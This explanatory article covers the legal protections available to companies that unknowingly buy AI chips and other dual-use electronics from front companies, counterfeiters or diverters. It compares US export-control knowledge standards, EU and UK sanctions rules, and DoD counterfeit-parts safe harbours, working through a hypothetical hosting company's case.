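# Due-diligence safe harbours for buyers of dual-use technology from suppliers later found non-genuine

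## Buyers, false suppliers and what a safe harbour protects against

A due-diligence safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a person from a specified liability if they made certain checks or took certain other steps, and kept proof of them. Such rules matter to companies that buy dual-use goods, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as the advanced chips that train and run AI models. Governments control who may receive these goods, and smugglers profit from evading the controls, so an honest buyer can end up with a supplier that is not what it claims to be. The rules on who then bears the loss are spread across export control, government procurement, sanctions and tax law, and they treat the deceived buyer very differently.

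Suppose a European hosting company, which rents out computing power, buys 64 AI servers from a reseller for $20 million. Each server holds eight chips, so the price is about $39,000 for each of the 512 chips. The reseller provides its company registration papers, an end-user statement (a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what) and a US export licence number. The hosting company files the papers and pays. Eight months later one server fails, and the manufacturer refuses to repair it because its records show that serial number going to another customer in another country. The reseller no longer answers the phone. When the hosting company checks the papers, it finds that the registration belongs to a firm that closed years ago and that the university named in the end-user statement never ordered a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department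 agency that runs export controls, never issued a licence with that number.

At this point the hosting company still has 63 working servers. What it stands to lose depends on what exactly the reseller was hiding.

### Four kinds of non-genuine supplier

A front company hides the people behind it and has a registration and a bank account but little or no business of its own. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives an example. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to buy controlled AI chips and send them to China, with fake contracts with customers in Malaysia and Thailand as cover.

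Anyone who trades with such a company risks a fine, and risks prosecution if the authorities think they took part knowingly. According to *Penalties*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the maximum civil fine as of January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the 64 servers, that means up to $40 million. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which might well be worse than a fine for a hosting company that runs on American chips, because it bars the company from any dealing in goods subject to US export rules and bars everyone else from dealing with it in those goods.

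Front companies also cause tax losses. A European business normally pays value added tax (VAT) to its supplier and deducts it from the VAT it owes the state. Some fraudulent suppliers collect the tax and disappear without paying it to the state. The tax authority can then refuse the deduction to a buyer who knew, or should have known, that the purchase was part of the fraud. At a VAT rate of 20 percent, the hosting company would lose $4 million if it were refused the deduction.

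A counterfeiter lies about the goods, for example by putting a new marking on an older chip or selling a used part from a scrapped board as new. The sale may not break export law at all. The buyer loses the purchase price and the cost of finding and replacing the bad parts. Buyers that supply the US military risk larger losses, because defence procurement rules generally stop them from charging the government for counterfeit parts or for replacing them.

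Diverted goods are genuine controlled goods that have been moved to a user, use or country for which they had no authorisation. In a case that US prosecutors announced in December 2025 as Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. According to Morrison Foerster, its members replaced the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand in US warehouses and declared the chips as "adapters". A buyer of such chips gets fully working hardware that it may not be allowed to use.

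The reason is *Part 764* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. It forbids anyone to buy, store, use, sell, transport, finance or service an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The rules apply to the goods wherever they go, including Europe. The hosting company may have bought the servers innocently, but because the ban also covers use, running them is a risk from the day the manufacturer explains the serial number. Selling them is a risk too, unless BIS permits the company to sell or keep using them. The manufacturer has the same reason not to repair them. The authorities may also seize the servers, and the owner can permanently lose property seized under the export laws. The hosting company would then have a claim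 for $20 million against a reseller it cannot find.

The remaining kind of supplier conceals who made a component, though it may be a solvent business with a real office and good products. Congress has banned US federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, starting on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, set out how the ban would work in a proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The ban would cover computing services as well as hardware. If the hosting company bought its servers after the ban began, rented them to a US agency and then found CXMT memory inside, it would have to report this within 72 hours. Certain chip designers that buy from SMIC and fail to report would also have to pay for the rework and could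 not charge the government for it.

These categories overlap. A front company may well sell diverted chips, and the reseller in the example probably did. The buyer often cannot tell for months which kind of supplier it has dealt with, and until then does not know which body of law it needs protection from.

### Fault and proof

Under strict liability, the act alone is enough to make someone liable. Fault-based liability also requires a state of mind, such as knowledge, intent or carelessness. US export control uses both. In a case brought by FedEx, the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington, explained that some violations require wilful or knowing conduct and that Commerce enforces others on a strict liability basis. FedEx argued that Commerce had no authority to hold it strictly liable for aiding and abetting other people's violations, and lost.

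Two years later, Amazon won in the same court against the Department of Agriculture, which had held it liable for helping sellers whose imports broke plant and animal health laws. According to Justia's case summary, *Amazon Services LLC v. AGRI* (2024), the judges held that civil liability for aiding and abetting generally requires "conscious and culpable participation", and that running a neutral warehouse and delivery service did not meet that standard. FedEx had the harder argument, though the two rulings still look hard to reconcile. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether, and Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022) reports that the court found no clear statutory command against the agency's reading and an earlier decision supporting it. A company that handles other people's goods can therefore be liable under one import or export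 law but not under another for much the same conduct.

A single company's dealings can also fall partly under a rule that requires knowledge and partly under one that does not. When the hosting company buys and uses the servers, the rule on handling tainted goods applies, which requires knowledge. If it then ships eight of the servers to its second site, in a country for which the chips need a licence, it has re-exported controlled goods without authorisation. The general ban on prohibited transactions in *Part 764* has no knowledge requirement in its wording, so the company's faith in the reseller's licence number might lower the fine but would not undo the violation.

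The party with the burden of proof must prove a disputed fact, and loses on that point if the proof falls short. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. A US prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while an agency seeking a civil fine usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence were an unanswered email in which the hosting company's purchasing manager asked why the servers cost 15 percent less than the market price, a jury could reasonably acquit, and an administrative judge could reasonably decide that the company knew.

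In disputes over false suppliers, the burden of proof will often matter more than the standard, because the person who knows the facts has disappeared. The hosting company loses if it must prove that a valid licence covered the servers, but the agency may lose if it must prove what the purchasing manager was thinking when the company paid. A rebuttable presumption shifts the burden by treating a fact as true until the other side proves otherwise. A legislator who wanted to help deceived buyers could therefore presume good faith in anyone who had confirmed the serial numbers with the manufacturer, and leave the agency to prove the contrary.

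### A safe harbour and its near relatives

In the strict sense, a safe harbour is a rule that specifies a liability, states the conditions in advance and removes that liability for everyone who meets them, so officials have no discretion to impose it anyway. People also use the term loosely for almost any rule that improves a careful buyer's position.

The proposed US procurement rule contains a safe harbour, which the FAR Council took from the statute. A contractor that reports on time that a product made by someone else contains a banned chip faces no civil liability on the basis of that report, and the government may not use the report to declare the contractor unfit for future contracts. The protection does not extend to criminal liability, and to qualify for it, a contractor that built the product itself must also make a documented effort to find and remove the banned chips.

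A safe harbour protects only against the liability stated in its rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a safe harbour from liability that arises from knowledge. An exporter who qualified would still have faced strict liability for shipping without a required licence.

A defence applies later than a safe harbour, when the accused has already done the forbidden thing or failed to prevent it and must prove an excuse to escape liability. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, for example, a company whose agent pays a bribe on its behalf commits an offence unless it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. This defence may protect a careful company as well as a safe harbour would, but the company learns whether its procedures were adequate only when a court decides.

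A presumption determines who must prove a fact, and it can favour either side. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips. When BIS introduced this presumption in January 2025, it gave chip factories and packaging firms three ways to overcome it, one of which relied on the chip's designer having BIS approval (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A factory that cannot use any of the routes open to it must treat the chip as restricted, even if it is not a data-centre chip.

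Mitigation lowers a penalty but leaves the liability in place. The usual example in US export control is voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own suspected violation. BIS treats this as a mitigating factor, but *Part 764* leaves the weight entirely to the agency's enforcement office, allows it to refer the case for criminal prosecution anyway, and states that disclosure creates no enforceable rights. A company gets this credit only if its report arrives before a US agency has learned substantially the same facts elsewhere and opened an inquiry. The hosting company, which heard about its serial number from the manufacturer, may still be in time, but a buyer that hears from an investigator is usually too late. If a company finds a significant violation of its own and deliberately decides not to report it, that decision counts against it.

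An enforcement policy is an agency's statement of how it intends to use its discretion. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. That rule had also moved an older licence requirement, from 2023, elsewhere in the regulations. The older requirement covers advanced chips bound for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Exporters asked whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule, and BIS answered that it had not, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported. A trader who read the announcement as a general amnesty would have shipped these chips without the required licence. Even a trader who read it correctly could rely only on BIS's stated intention, because the rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded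 it in November 2026.

These differences matter financially to the hosting company. Its lawyers could tell the board that a particular liability was gone if the company had a true safe harbour, but could only give an estimate with any of the others.

### The buyer as seller

The hosting company bought the servers to sell access to them, so it relies on the reseller's documents and must also check those of its own customers. Lawyers call these checks know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which require a seller to identify a customer, its owners and its intended use of the product.

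US chip controls increasingly depend on companies in this position. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026), issued in January, made licences for certain chip sales to China conditional on the recipient running "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, may also require the owner or operator of a data centre outside the United States to get a licence long after delivery, if it starts to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. TechCrunch estimates the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 512 chips in the example would fall below that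 threshold if they were H100s or H200s, unless the company pooled them with enough capacity at another site.

Exporters must also now obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has a red flag, a warning sign that it must resolve before it ships. So when the hosting company next orders servers from a genuine supplier, that supplier will want to see its customer files.

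A front company can pose as a customer as easily as it can pose as a supplier. Janford Realtor, for example, was a customer of the firms that sold it chips. If the hosting company rents 400 chips to a start-up whose registration papers turn out to be false, as the reseller's were, it will again say that it was deceived. BIS and the exporter that relied on the hosting company's answers will both ask what it did to check the start-up.

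## What a buyer may not ignore: knowledge and warning signs in export control law

When a company tells BIS that a supplier deceived it, BIS will look for evidence of what the company knew and when. That evidence matters because General Prohibition Ten, the main US rule that reaches buyers, applies only to people who know of a violation. Knowledge has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech, and a company can have it even if nobody there was certain.

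### What counts as knowledge

BIS defines knowledge in Part 772 of the EAR, and the same definition covers "reason to know" and "reason to believe". The circumstance that must be known varies from rule to rule, but it is often the customer's identity. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) gives the example of Bosch, the German engineering group, which agreed to a fine of about $36 million in June 2026. Two of its German subsidiaries had used equipment derived from US technology to make sensors and software for Huawei. The Chinese telecoms company is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that generally cannot receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. Bosch knew that the products were for Huawei or its affiliates, and that was enough to trigger the licence requirement, even though, in BIS's account, its compliance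 team lacked the expertise to deal with the rule, which was new at the time.

Knowledge includes both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. BIS does not specify what percentage counts as a high probability. On this wording, a buyer who was careless and never noticed anything odd does not have knowledge.

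BIS may infer awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning them. A purchasing manager disregards known facts by paying after seeing that two documents contradict each other, and avoids facts by telling staff never to ask a reseller where its stock comes from. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the high-probability test has been in the EAR since 1996, and US anti-bribery law has used the same concept since 1988 to deal with bribes paid through agents. In both fields, a company can deal through an intermediary and prefer not to ask what the intermediary does.

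In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of knowledge, but the old wording still stands. The agency sometimes argues as if it had made the change. Its case against Cadence, a US maker of chip-design software, rested partly on the allegation that Cadence had "reason to know" that one of its customers was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS also alleged Cadence was aware of circumstances that "should have prompted further diligence", which sounds much more like negligence than awareness of a high probability. Cadence admitted the conduct and settled in July 2025, so no court had to decide whether the lower standard would have been enough.

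### General Prohibition Ten

BIS's *Part 736* sets out the ten general prohibitions in the EAR. Most concern someone who exports, re-exports or transfers goods. General Prohibition Ten also covers buyers and users, because it matches almost word for word the ban in Part 764 on dealing in tainted goods. Both apply even before a violation has happened, if the person knows that one is about to occur or is intended.

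It does not matter who committed the original violation, or whether the hosting company ever dealt with that person. The violation need not be a shipment without a licence, because Part 764 also forbids making false statements to US officials, directly or through others, in order to export something. If the servers left the United States using a forged end-user statement, a violation has occurred in connection with them, even if the chips would have needed no licence for the country where they are now.

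Licence exceptions, which allow many exports without an individual licence, do not help either, because none applies to General Prohibition Ten. The prohibition also does not lapse with time. In September 2025 BIS fined Hallewell Ventures, a British Virgin Islands company, and its owner $374,474 for flying a $73 million business jet from the Maldives to Moscow without a licence in March 2022. BIS counted more than 70 later flights and maintenance events and noted that any flight after the unlicensed one was a further violation under General Prohibition Ten, but it charged only the Moscow flight. It is unclear how BIS would count violations for a server that runs day and night, but the number could be large.

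Under Part 764, any person, including a buyer who has done nothing wrong, may notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of a violation and apply for permission to continue the forbidden activity. The application must describe the violation, the goods, their value, the parties involved and the intended use. If BIS agrees, future use within the terms of the permission is lawful. Returning the goods to the United States requires only a notification.

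### Red flags and the duty to ask

The "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to BIS's *Part 732*, explains how BIS expects companies to behave under the knowledge standard. A company should first look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper user, use or destination. If it finds one, it has a duty to inquire and should then reassess everything it has learned. The deal can go ahead if there is a satisfactory explanation. Otherwise the company should refrain, or send BIS the facts, for example in a licence application, and wait.

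The guidance also warns companies against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff not to let customers talk about where the goods will end up. BIS says that such a policy gives no protection and would usually increase a penalty. It can also treat what one employee knows as the knowledge of the whole firm, so staff need a way to pass their doubts to someone senior. Cadence's legal team had found the red flags that linked the customer to the military university and worked to end the relationship, but the company then exported to another entity associated with it. BIS treated those exports as violations of General Prohibition Ten. The combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

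Most of the listed red flags describe a suspicious customer, because BIS wrote them for sellers. Examples are a customer with little business background, a refusal of routine installation, an odd shipping route and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A buyer has to apply them to the supplier instead. A reseller that has no trading history, or that cannot offer the manufacturer's normal installation and warranty, should worry a buyer for much the same reasons.

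Two later entries come closer to the hosting company's position. One concerns orders in which the ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and it mentions advanced computing items by name. The other concerns an item whose licence history is uncertain, and it extends to requests to install, service or upgrade the item. When the hosting company asked the manufacturer to repair its failed server, the manufacturer had exactly this red flag in front of it. (BIS has published other red flags specific to data centres.)

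If a company has no red flags, it has no duty to verify or "go behind" what the other side says, unless the EAR expressly require it to check. It may rely on those statements and repeat them in its own export documents. This spares a small buyer from having to investigate every supplier.

The BIS guidance on red flags is not a safe harbour. BIS states that it neither changes nor interprets the EAR, and says only that a company "should be able to proceed". The guidance concerns rules that depend on knowledge, so it does not help with rules that apply regardless of what a company knew. The list of red flags is also illustrative, so BIS can decide after the event that an unlisted circumstance should have aroused suspicion. A price 15 percent below the market, for example, is not on the list, but few investigators would ignore it.

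### Liability without knowledge

BIS enforces several general prohibitions on a strict liability basis, including the basic one on exporting controlled goods without a licence. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026) reports that BIS fined Coastal $1.7 million over sales to two subsidiaries of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, while alleging that Coastal either had no formal compliance procedures or did not know about the licence requirement. Ignorance of the requirement did not prevent liability, and BIS suspended the fine for a year because of Coastal's limited ability to pay.

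The case of Alpha and Omega Semiconductor (AOS), a Californian designer of power chips, is the best illustration because BIS alleged knowledge for only part of the conduct it charged. The facts below come from BIS's *Order Relating to Alpha and Omega Semiconductor Incorporated*, which ended the case in the summer of 2025.

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, while AOS was trying to become one of its suppliers. AOS stopped shipping and consulted outside lawyers. Around 18 May the lawyers advised that products assembled in China with little controlled US content would fall outside the EAR, but said they had no facts about the particular products and suggested that AOS halt supply if it was unsure. On 28 May, after AOS executives met Huawei in China, an employee in Taiwan emailed colleagues in the United States to say that the company could supply Huawei, and asked for 200 samples.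 The samples went out the same day. By 7 June AOS had made four shipments totalling about 600 items.

The samples were not on the US control list, and AOS had designed and made them abroad. They would probably have needed no licence if they had gone to Huawei from a factory in China, but they were subject to the EAR because they left from the United States. BIS charged these four shipments under the general ban on prohibited conduct and did not allege knowledge.

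On about 16 June the lawyers sent draft guidance that nothing from the United States, or passing through it, could go to Huawei. AOS did not distribute this guidance to its employees. It made eleven more shipments, about 1,056 items, up to 22 November. BIS charged AOS with acting with knowledge of a violation in all eleven.

The employees who packed the boxes in October may have known no more than they did in May, but the company now had a clear written answer. BIS did not charge knowledge on the basis of the May advice to stop if unsure, although a stricter agency could have called the four early shipments a conscious disregard of a warning. This is limited evidence because the two sides negotiated the settlement, but it suggests that BIS finds knowledge easiest to charge when a specific document contradicts what the company went on to do. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Department of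 Commerce Settles With Semiconductor Developer Over Exports of Foreign-Produced Electronics* (2025), concluded that AOS might have prevented at least the last eleven violations by circulating the advice.

AOS paid $4.25 million, roughly three quarters of the maximum of about $5.6 million for fifteen violations at the usual cap of $374,474 each. This assumes that no shipment of samples was valuable enough to raise the cap, which is the same with or without knowledge. The four early shipments could have cost AOS up to $1.5 million. The business unit involved never earned significant revenue, and AOS closed it in 2021. Alpha & Omega Semiconductor (2025) said that the investigation lasted more than five years and led to no criminal charges.

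For a deceived buyer, the date of the lawyers' guidance matters most in this case. A manufacturer's message that a serial number belongs to a customer in another country would probably have the same effect as the guidance.

### When the buyer cannot see how a chip was made

A buyer can ask a manufacturer about a serial number, but it is much less likely to find out which software and machines a factory used to make a chip. Those tools can also determine whether the chip is lawful to use, because US rules cover many foreign-made chips if the designer or the factory relied on certain US technology.

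BIS applied General Prohibition Ten to Chinese AI chips in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued on 13 May 2025. The guidance covers chips that exceed the US performance thresholds for advanced computing and whose developer or producer has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS presumes that the prohibition applies to three listed examples, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It said that the list was incomplete and that the prohibition could also apply to boards and servers.

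Such chips probably depend on US software, or on manufacturing equipment derived from US technology, so the EAR probably cover them. A licence was therefore probably necessary when the designer sent its files to the factory and when the factory sent back the finished chips. The involvement of a company on the Entity List may also have made a licence necessary. Unless someone obtained those licences, making the chip probably involved a violation, and anyone who now buys or uses the chip is dealing with an item tainted by that violation.

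BIS wrote that there was a "high probability" that the chips had required authorisation. The phrase comes from its definition of knowledge, and the choice was surely deliberate. A company that has read the guidance will find it hard to argue that it was unaware of a high probability. The law firm Freshfields concluded in *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that the guidance in effect requires a licence for any use of these chips. That goes further than the text, because guidance cannot create a licence requirement, and a company facing a charge could still argue that BIS had not shown that its particular chips were made in violation of the rules. Few companies would want to be the first to test that argument, since the penalties include imprisonment and the loss of access to American goods.

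BIS advises buyers to confirm with the supplier that both the transfer of the design files to the factory and the transfer of the chips back were authorised. This is reasonable advice when the supplier is honest, but BIS does not say what confirmation would be sufficient or promise not to act against a buyer whose confirmation turns out to be forged. Its only firm promise is an enforcement policy for laboratories, under which it will not act against someone who obtains a chip solely to analyse or test its technical capabilities.

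If a reseller conceals the maker by putting an invented brand on an Ascend chip, the buyer may have read the guidance carefully and still not know that it applies. Its knowledge would begin when a technician removed the heat sink and found Huawei's markings, or earlier if the price, the software or the brand's lack of history should have been a red flag.

### Suppliers owned by listed companies

Traders normally compare the names of everyone in a transaction with the Entity List. For a long time BIS applied the list only to the companies named on it, so a subsidiary with a different name was not covered. BIS changed this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, under which any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities would automatically face the same restrictions (Federal Register, 2025). Listed owners' shares are added together, so a reseller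 owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would fall under the rule even though neither controlled it.

The rule would also add a red flag, number 29 on BIS's list, requiring an exporter that knew a customer had a listed shareholder to establish the exact percentage that shareholder owned. If it could not, the exporter would need a licence wherever the shareholder's listed status would require one.

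The rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with China, BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. It was due to return automatically the next day, but in November 2026 BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The extension follows a September agreement between the two governments to prolong their trade truce to the same date, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

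In early December 2026, therefore, an unlisted company is not restricted merely because listed companies own half of it. The listed companies themselves remain restricted, and the ordinary duties of due diligence still apply. A listed shareholder may well be a reason to ask who will actually receive the goods.

The affiliates rule matters to buyers even though it is directed at exporters. Suppose the reseller in the example were 55 percent owned by listed companies. If the rule returns in January, a manufacturer that sells to the reseller without a licence will commit a violation, and the servers will be tainted before they reach the hosting company. The same may be true of servers that such a reseller received during the six weeks in 2025 when the rule was in force. A careful buyer should therefore ask when the servers were originally exported as well as who owns the reseller.

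### The European and British tests

EU export control law has no general equivalent of General Prohibition Ten. The Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) controls exports and related activities such as brokering, technical assistance and transit. It does not forbid a company to buy or use a server solely because someone else exported it unlawfully from the United States.

For goods on the EU's control list, an exporter needs authorisation whatever it knows, and each member state sets the penalties. Knowledge matters for unlisted dual-use goods. If an exporter is "aware" that they are intended for certain uses, such as chemical weapons or a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, it must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend the requirement to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion. The Regulation does not define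 "aware". In its 2024 guidelines on surveillance technology, the European Commission took it to mean positive knowledge, so a mere possibility of misuse is not enough, but added that an exporter must take steps to inform itself.

The EU's sanctions on trade with Russia are more generous to a deceived company. Under Article 10 of Regulation 833/2014, people incur no liability of any kind, civil or criminal, if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would infringe the Regulation. This comes close to a safe harbour, but the Article does not list the checks a company must make, so a company cannot be sure in advance that it qualifies. In June 2024 the Council of the EU narrowed the protection through the preamble to an amending regulation, which states that a company cannot rely on Article 10 if it failed to carry out appropriate due diligence, including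 taking account of public or easily obtained information.

"Reasonable cause to suspect" is easier for an authority to establish than the American "awareness of a high probability", since it does not depend on whether the company noticed anything. But Article 10 protects an innocent company against every kind of liability under the Regulation, while in the United States lack of knowledge protects it only where the rule requires knowledge.

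The United Kingdom has moved away from the European approach for civil fines. Since June 2022 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, part of the Treasury, has been able to fine a person for breaching financial sanctions without showing that they knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that they were doing so. Criminal prosecution still requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect. In October 2024 the government gave a new office similar powers over some trade sanctions. Good checks can persuade these offices to reduce a fine or take no action, but they are not a defence.

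Suppose the hosting company had bought its servers through a British subsidiary, from a reseller secretly owned by a Russian businessman whose assets were frozen under both UK and EU sanctions. The $20 million payment would breach UK law however well he had hidden his ownership. Under the penalty limits introduced in 2017, the fine could reach half the value of the breach, or $10 million. An EU company that made the same payment would not be liable under the EU's asset-freeze rules, which contain a clause like Article 10, as long as it had no reasonable cause to suspect that he owned the reseller.

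### The 512 chips under US and EU law

The hosting company's liability depends on what it does with the servers. The table covers a company in an EU country and chips that are subject to the EAR.

| What the hosting company does | US export rules | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys and runs the servers, with no red flags | No violation of General Prohibition Ten | It exports nothing, so it needs no authorisation |
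| Goes on running them after the manufacturer explains the serial number | Probable violation of General Prohibition Ten, unless BIS gives permission | Still no export |
| Ships eight servers to its site in a non-EU country for which the chips need a US licence | Violation without a licence, even in good faith | It needs authorisation if the servers are on the EU list, whatever it knew |
| Sells eight servers to a dealer in Kazakhstan, who sends them to Russia | Possible liability for causing or aiding the violation; BIS holds that it need not prove knowledge | No liability under the Russia sanctions if it did not know and had no reasonable cause to suspect |

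The purchase is the hardest part to judge. The reseller's registration papers belonged to a firm that had closed years before, which a search of the public company register would have revealed. If nothing else looked wrong, the hosting company had no duty under the BIS guidance to make that search. Under the EU's standard for Article 10, failing to search could defeat the company's defence, because the information was public and easy to obtain. A company that sells to the dealer in Kazakhstan should therefore look up the dealer, even if its American lawyers consider the paperwork sufficient.

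If the purchasing manager sent an email about the low price and got no answer, it would be evidence in the United States that someone had noticed an abnormal circumstance. Under the guidance, the company then had to resolve the doubt before it paid, and leaving the question unanswered did not do that. BIS could attribute the manager's doubts to the company even if the directors never heard of them. It would still have to argue that an unexplained discount amounted to awareness of a high probability, and the company could reply that discounts have many innocent causes. A note from the manager recording a plausible explanation, and how they had checked it, would help the company a great deal. The EAR already require companies to keep records of transactions for five years.

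The manufacturer's message about the serial number leaves much less room for argument. One server with the wrong history does not prove that the other 63 are tainted, but they came from the same seller with the same false licence number, and the reseller's disappearance makes an innocent explanation unlikely. The company's safest course is to switch the servers off, notify BIS and apply for permission to use them. That would idle about $19.7 million worth of working hardware that customers rent, for an unknown period, because Part 764 sets no deadline for BIS to reply.

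## Safe harbours for electronic parts bought for the US government

Export control law does not specify which checks are enough to protect a buyer. US procurement law comes closer, at least for electronic parts. The Department of Defense (DoD) already has a safe harbour for contractors that buy counterfeits by mistake, and in February 2026 the FAR Council proposed two more for contractors that find banned Chinese chips in what they sell. The DoD rule mainly protects contractors that bought carefully, while the proposed ones would mainly protect contractors that report quickly.

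### How common counterfeit parts are

The best-known evidence dates from 2012, when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that it had used a fictitious company to buy 16 military-grade parts through internet trading platforms. None was legitimate. Twelve of the orders used genuine part numbers, and a laboratory found that all twelve parts were suspect counterfeits with false markings. The GAO made up the part numbers for the other four, and sellers supplied parts anyway. Because the GAO had asked for rare parts and impossible date codes, the result does not mean that most military parts are fake.

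More recent figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of counterfeit and substandard parts, mostly from independent distributors and test laboratories. ERAI's *2024 Annual Report*, by Damir Akhoundov, lists 1,055 reported parts, the most since 2015. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists 748 for the following year and classes about 69 percent of them as suspect counterfeits. Most of the fall is due to a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in 2024. Makers of finished equipment filed fewer than 1 percent of the 2025 reports, so the count probably reflects who reports as much as how many counterfeits there are.

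About 60 percent of the parts reported in 2025 were obsolete. This is a problem for the armed forces, which keep equipment running long after its chips go out of production. But 36 percent were still in production, so their buyers could have gone to an authorised seller. Testing does not always catch a fake. Of the suspect counterfeits, 24 percent had passed an electrical test and 12 percent had failed one. Akhoundov thinks the true pass rate is higher because people often leave successful tests out of their reports.

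### The three conditions

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top. A contractor that builds counterfeit chips into a radar may have to open hundreds of units to get them out, so it matters a great deal whether that work is an allowable cost. (Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor normally has to absorb the bill anyway.)

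DoD's answer is in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its additions to the general federal purchasing rules. Under DFARS's *231.205-71 Costs related to counterfeit electronic parts and suspect counterfeit electronic parts*, neither the parts nor the rework are allowable costs unless the contractor meets three conditions:

- It has a working system to detect and avoid counterfeits, and DoD has reviewed and approved that system.
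- The parts were government property that DoD supplied for the contract, or the contractor bought them under DoD's rules on sources.
- It gives written notice within 60 days of becoming aware of the counterfeit or suspect parts, both to the contracting officers concerned and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), through which agencies and companies share warnings about bad parts.

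The contractor need not notify GIDEP if it is a foreign company with no office in the United States, or if the part is the subject of a criminal investigation.

Because the costs are unallowable "unless" all these conditions are met, in practice the contractor has to show that it meets them. There is no special procedure. The contracting officer asks the Defense Contract Management Agency whether the contractor meets the conditions, and if the contractor does not, the Defense Contract Audit Agency works out how much to disallow, according to DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016).

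After companies complained that an early draft would have treated genuine parts with manufacturing defects as counterfeit, DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2014) limited the definition of a counterfeit to parts that someone had misrepresented. It left out words such as "negligently", on the grounds that a supplier's carelessness has no bearing on whether a part is counterfeit. A diverted AI chip that still has its original markings, and that the seller describes correctly, is therefore not a counterfeit, so this safe harbour does not protect its buyer.

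### Where a contractor may buy

DFARS's *252.246-7008 Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), a contract clause, requires contractors to start with the safest sources and allows riskier ones only when the safer ones cannot supply the part.

| Source | When the contractor may use it | Who is responsible for authenticity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or sellers that buy the part only from them | Always, and first for any part that is in production or in stock there | The contractor must be able to trace the part back to the manufacturer, or else test it |
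| A supplier that the contractor has itself vetted and approved | When the part is out of production and the sources above have no stock | The contractor expressly assumes responsibility |
| Anyone else | When none of the sources above can supply the part | The contractor must tell the contracting officer promptly, then inspect, test and authenticate the part and keep the results |
| Government stock | When DoD has authorised the contractor to order from it | The government, which replaces counterfeits free of charge and considers allowing more time |

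The duties for "anyone else" also apply if a subcontractor refuses to accept the clause, or if the contractor cannot confirm that a part is new and that its supplier has not mixed it with used stock.

Tracing depends on paperwork, which a dishonest supplier can forge. Suppose a broker says it buys a certain chip only from the manufacturer and shows invoices to prove it. If the invoices are false, the contractor has not bought from a permitted source in the top row of the table. The clause has no exception for a buyer who reasonably believed the broker. The contractor might still argue that it complied with the rules for another source, but those involve testing or notice that it probably didn't think it needed. As worded, the safe harbour may therefore not protect a careful buyer whose supplier lied about where the parts came from.

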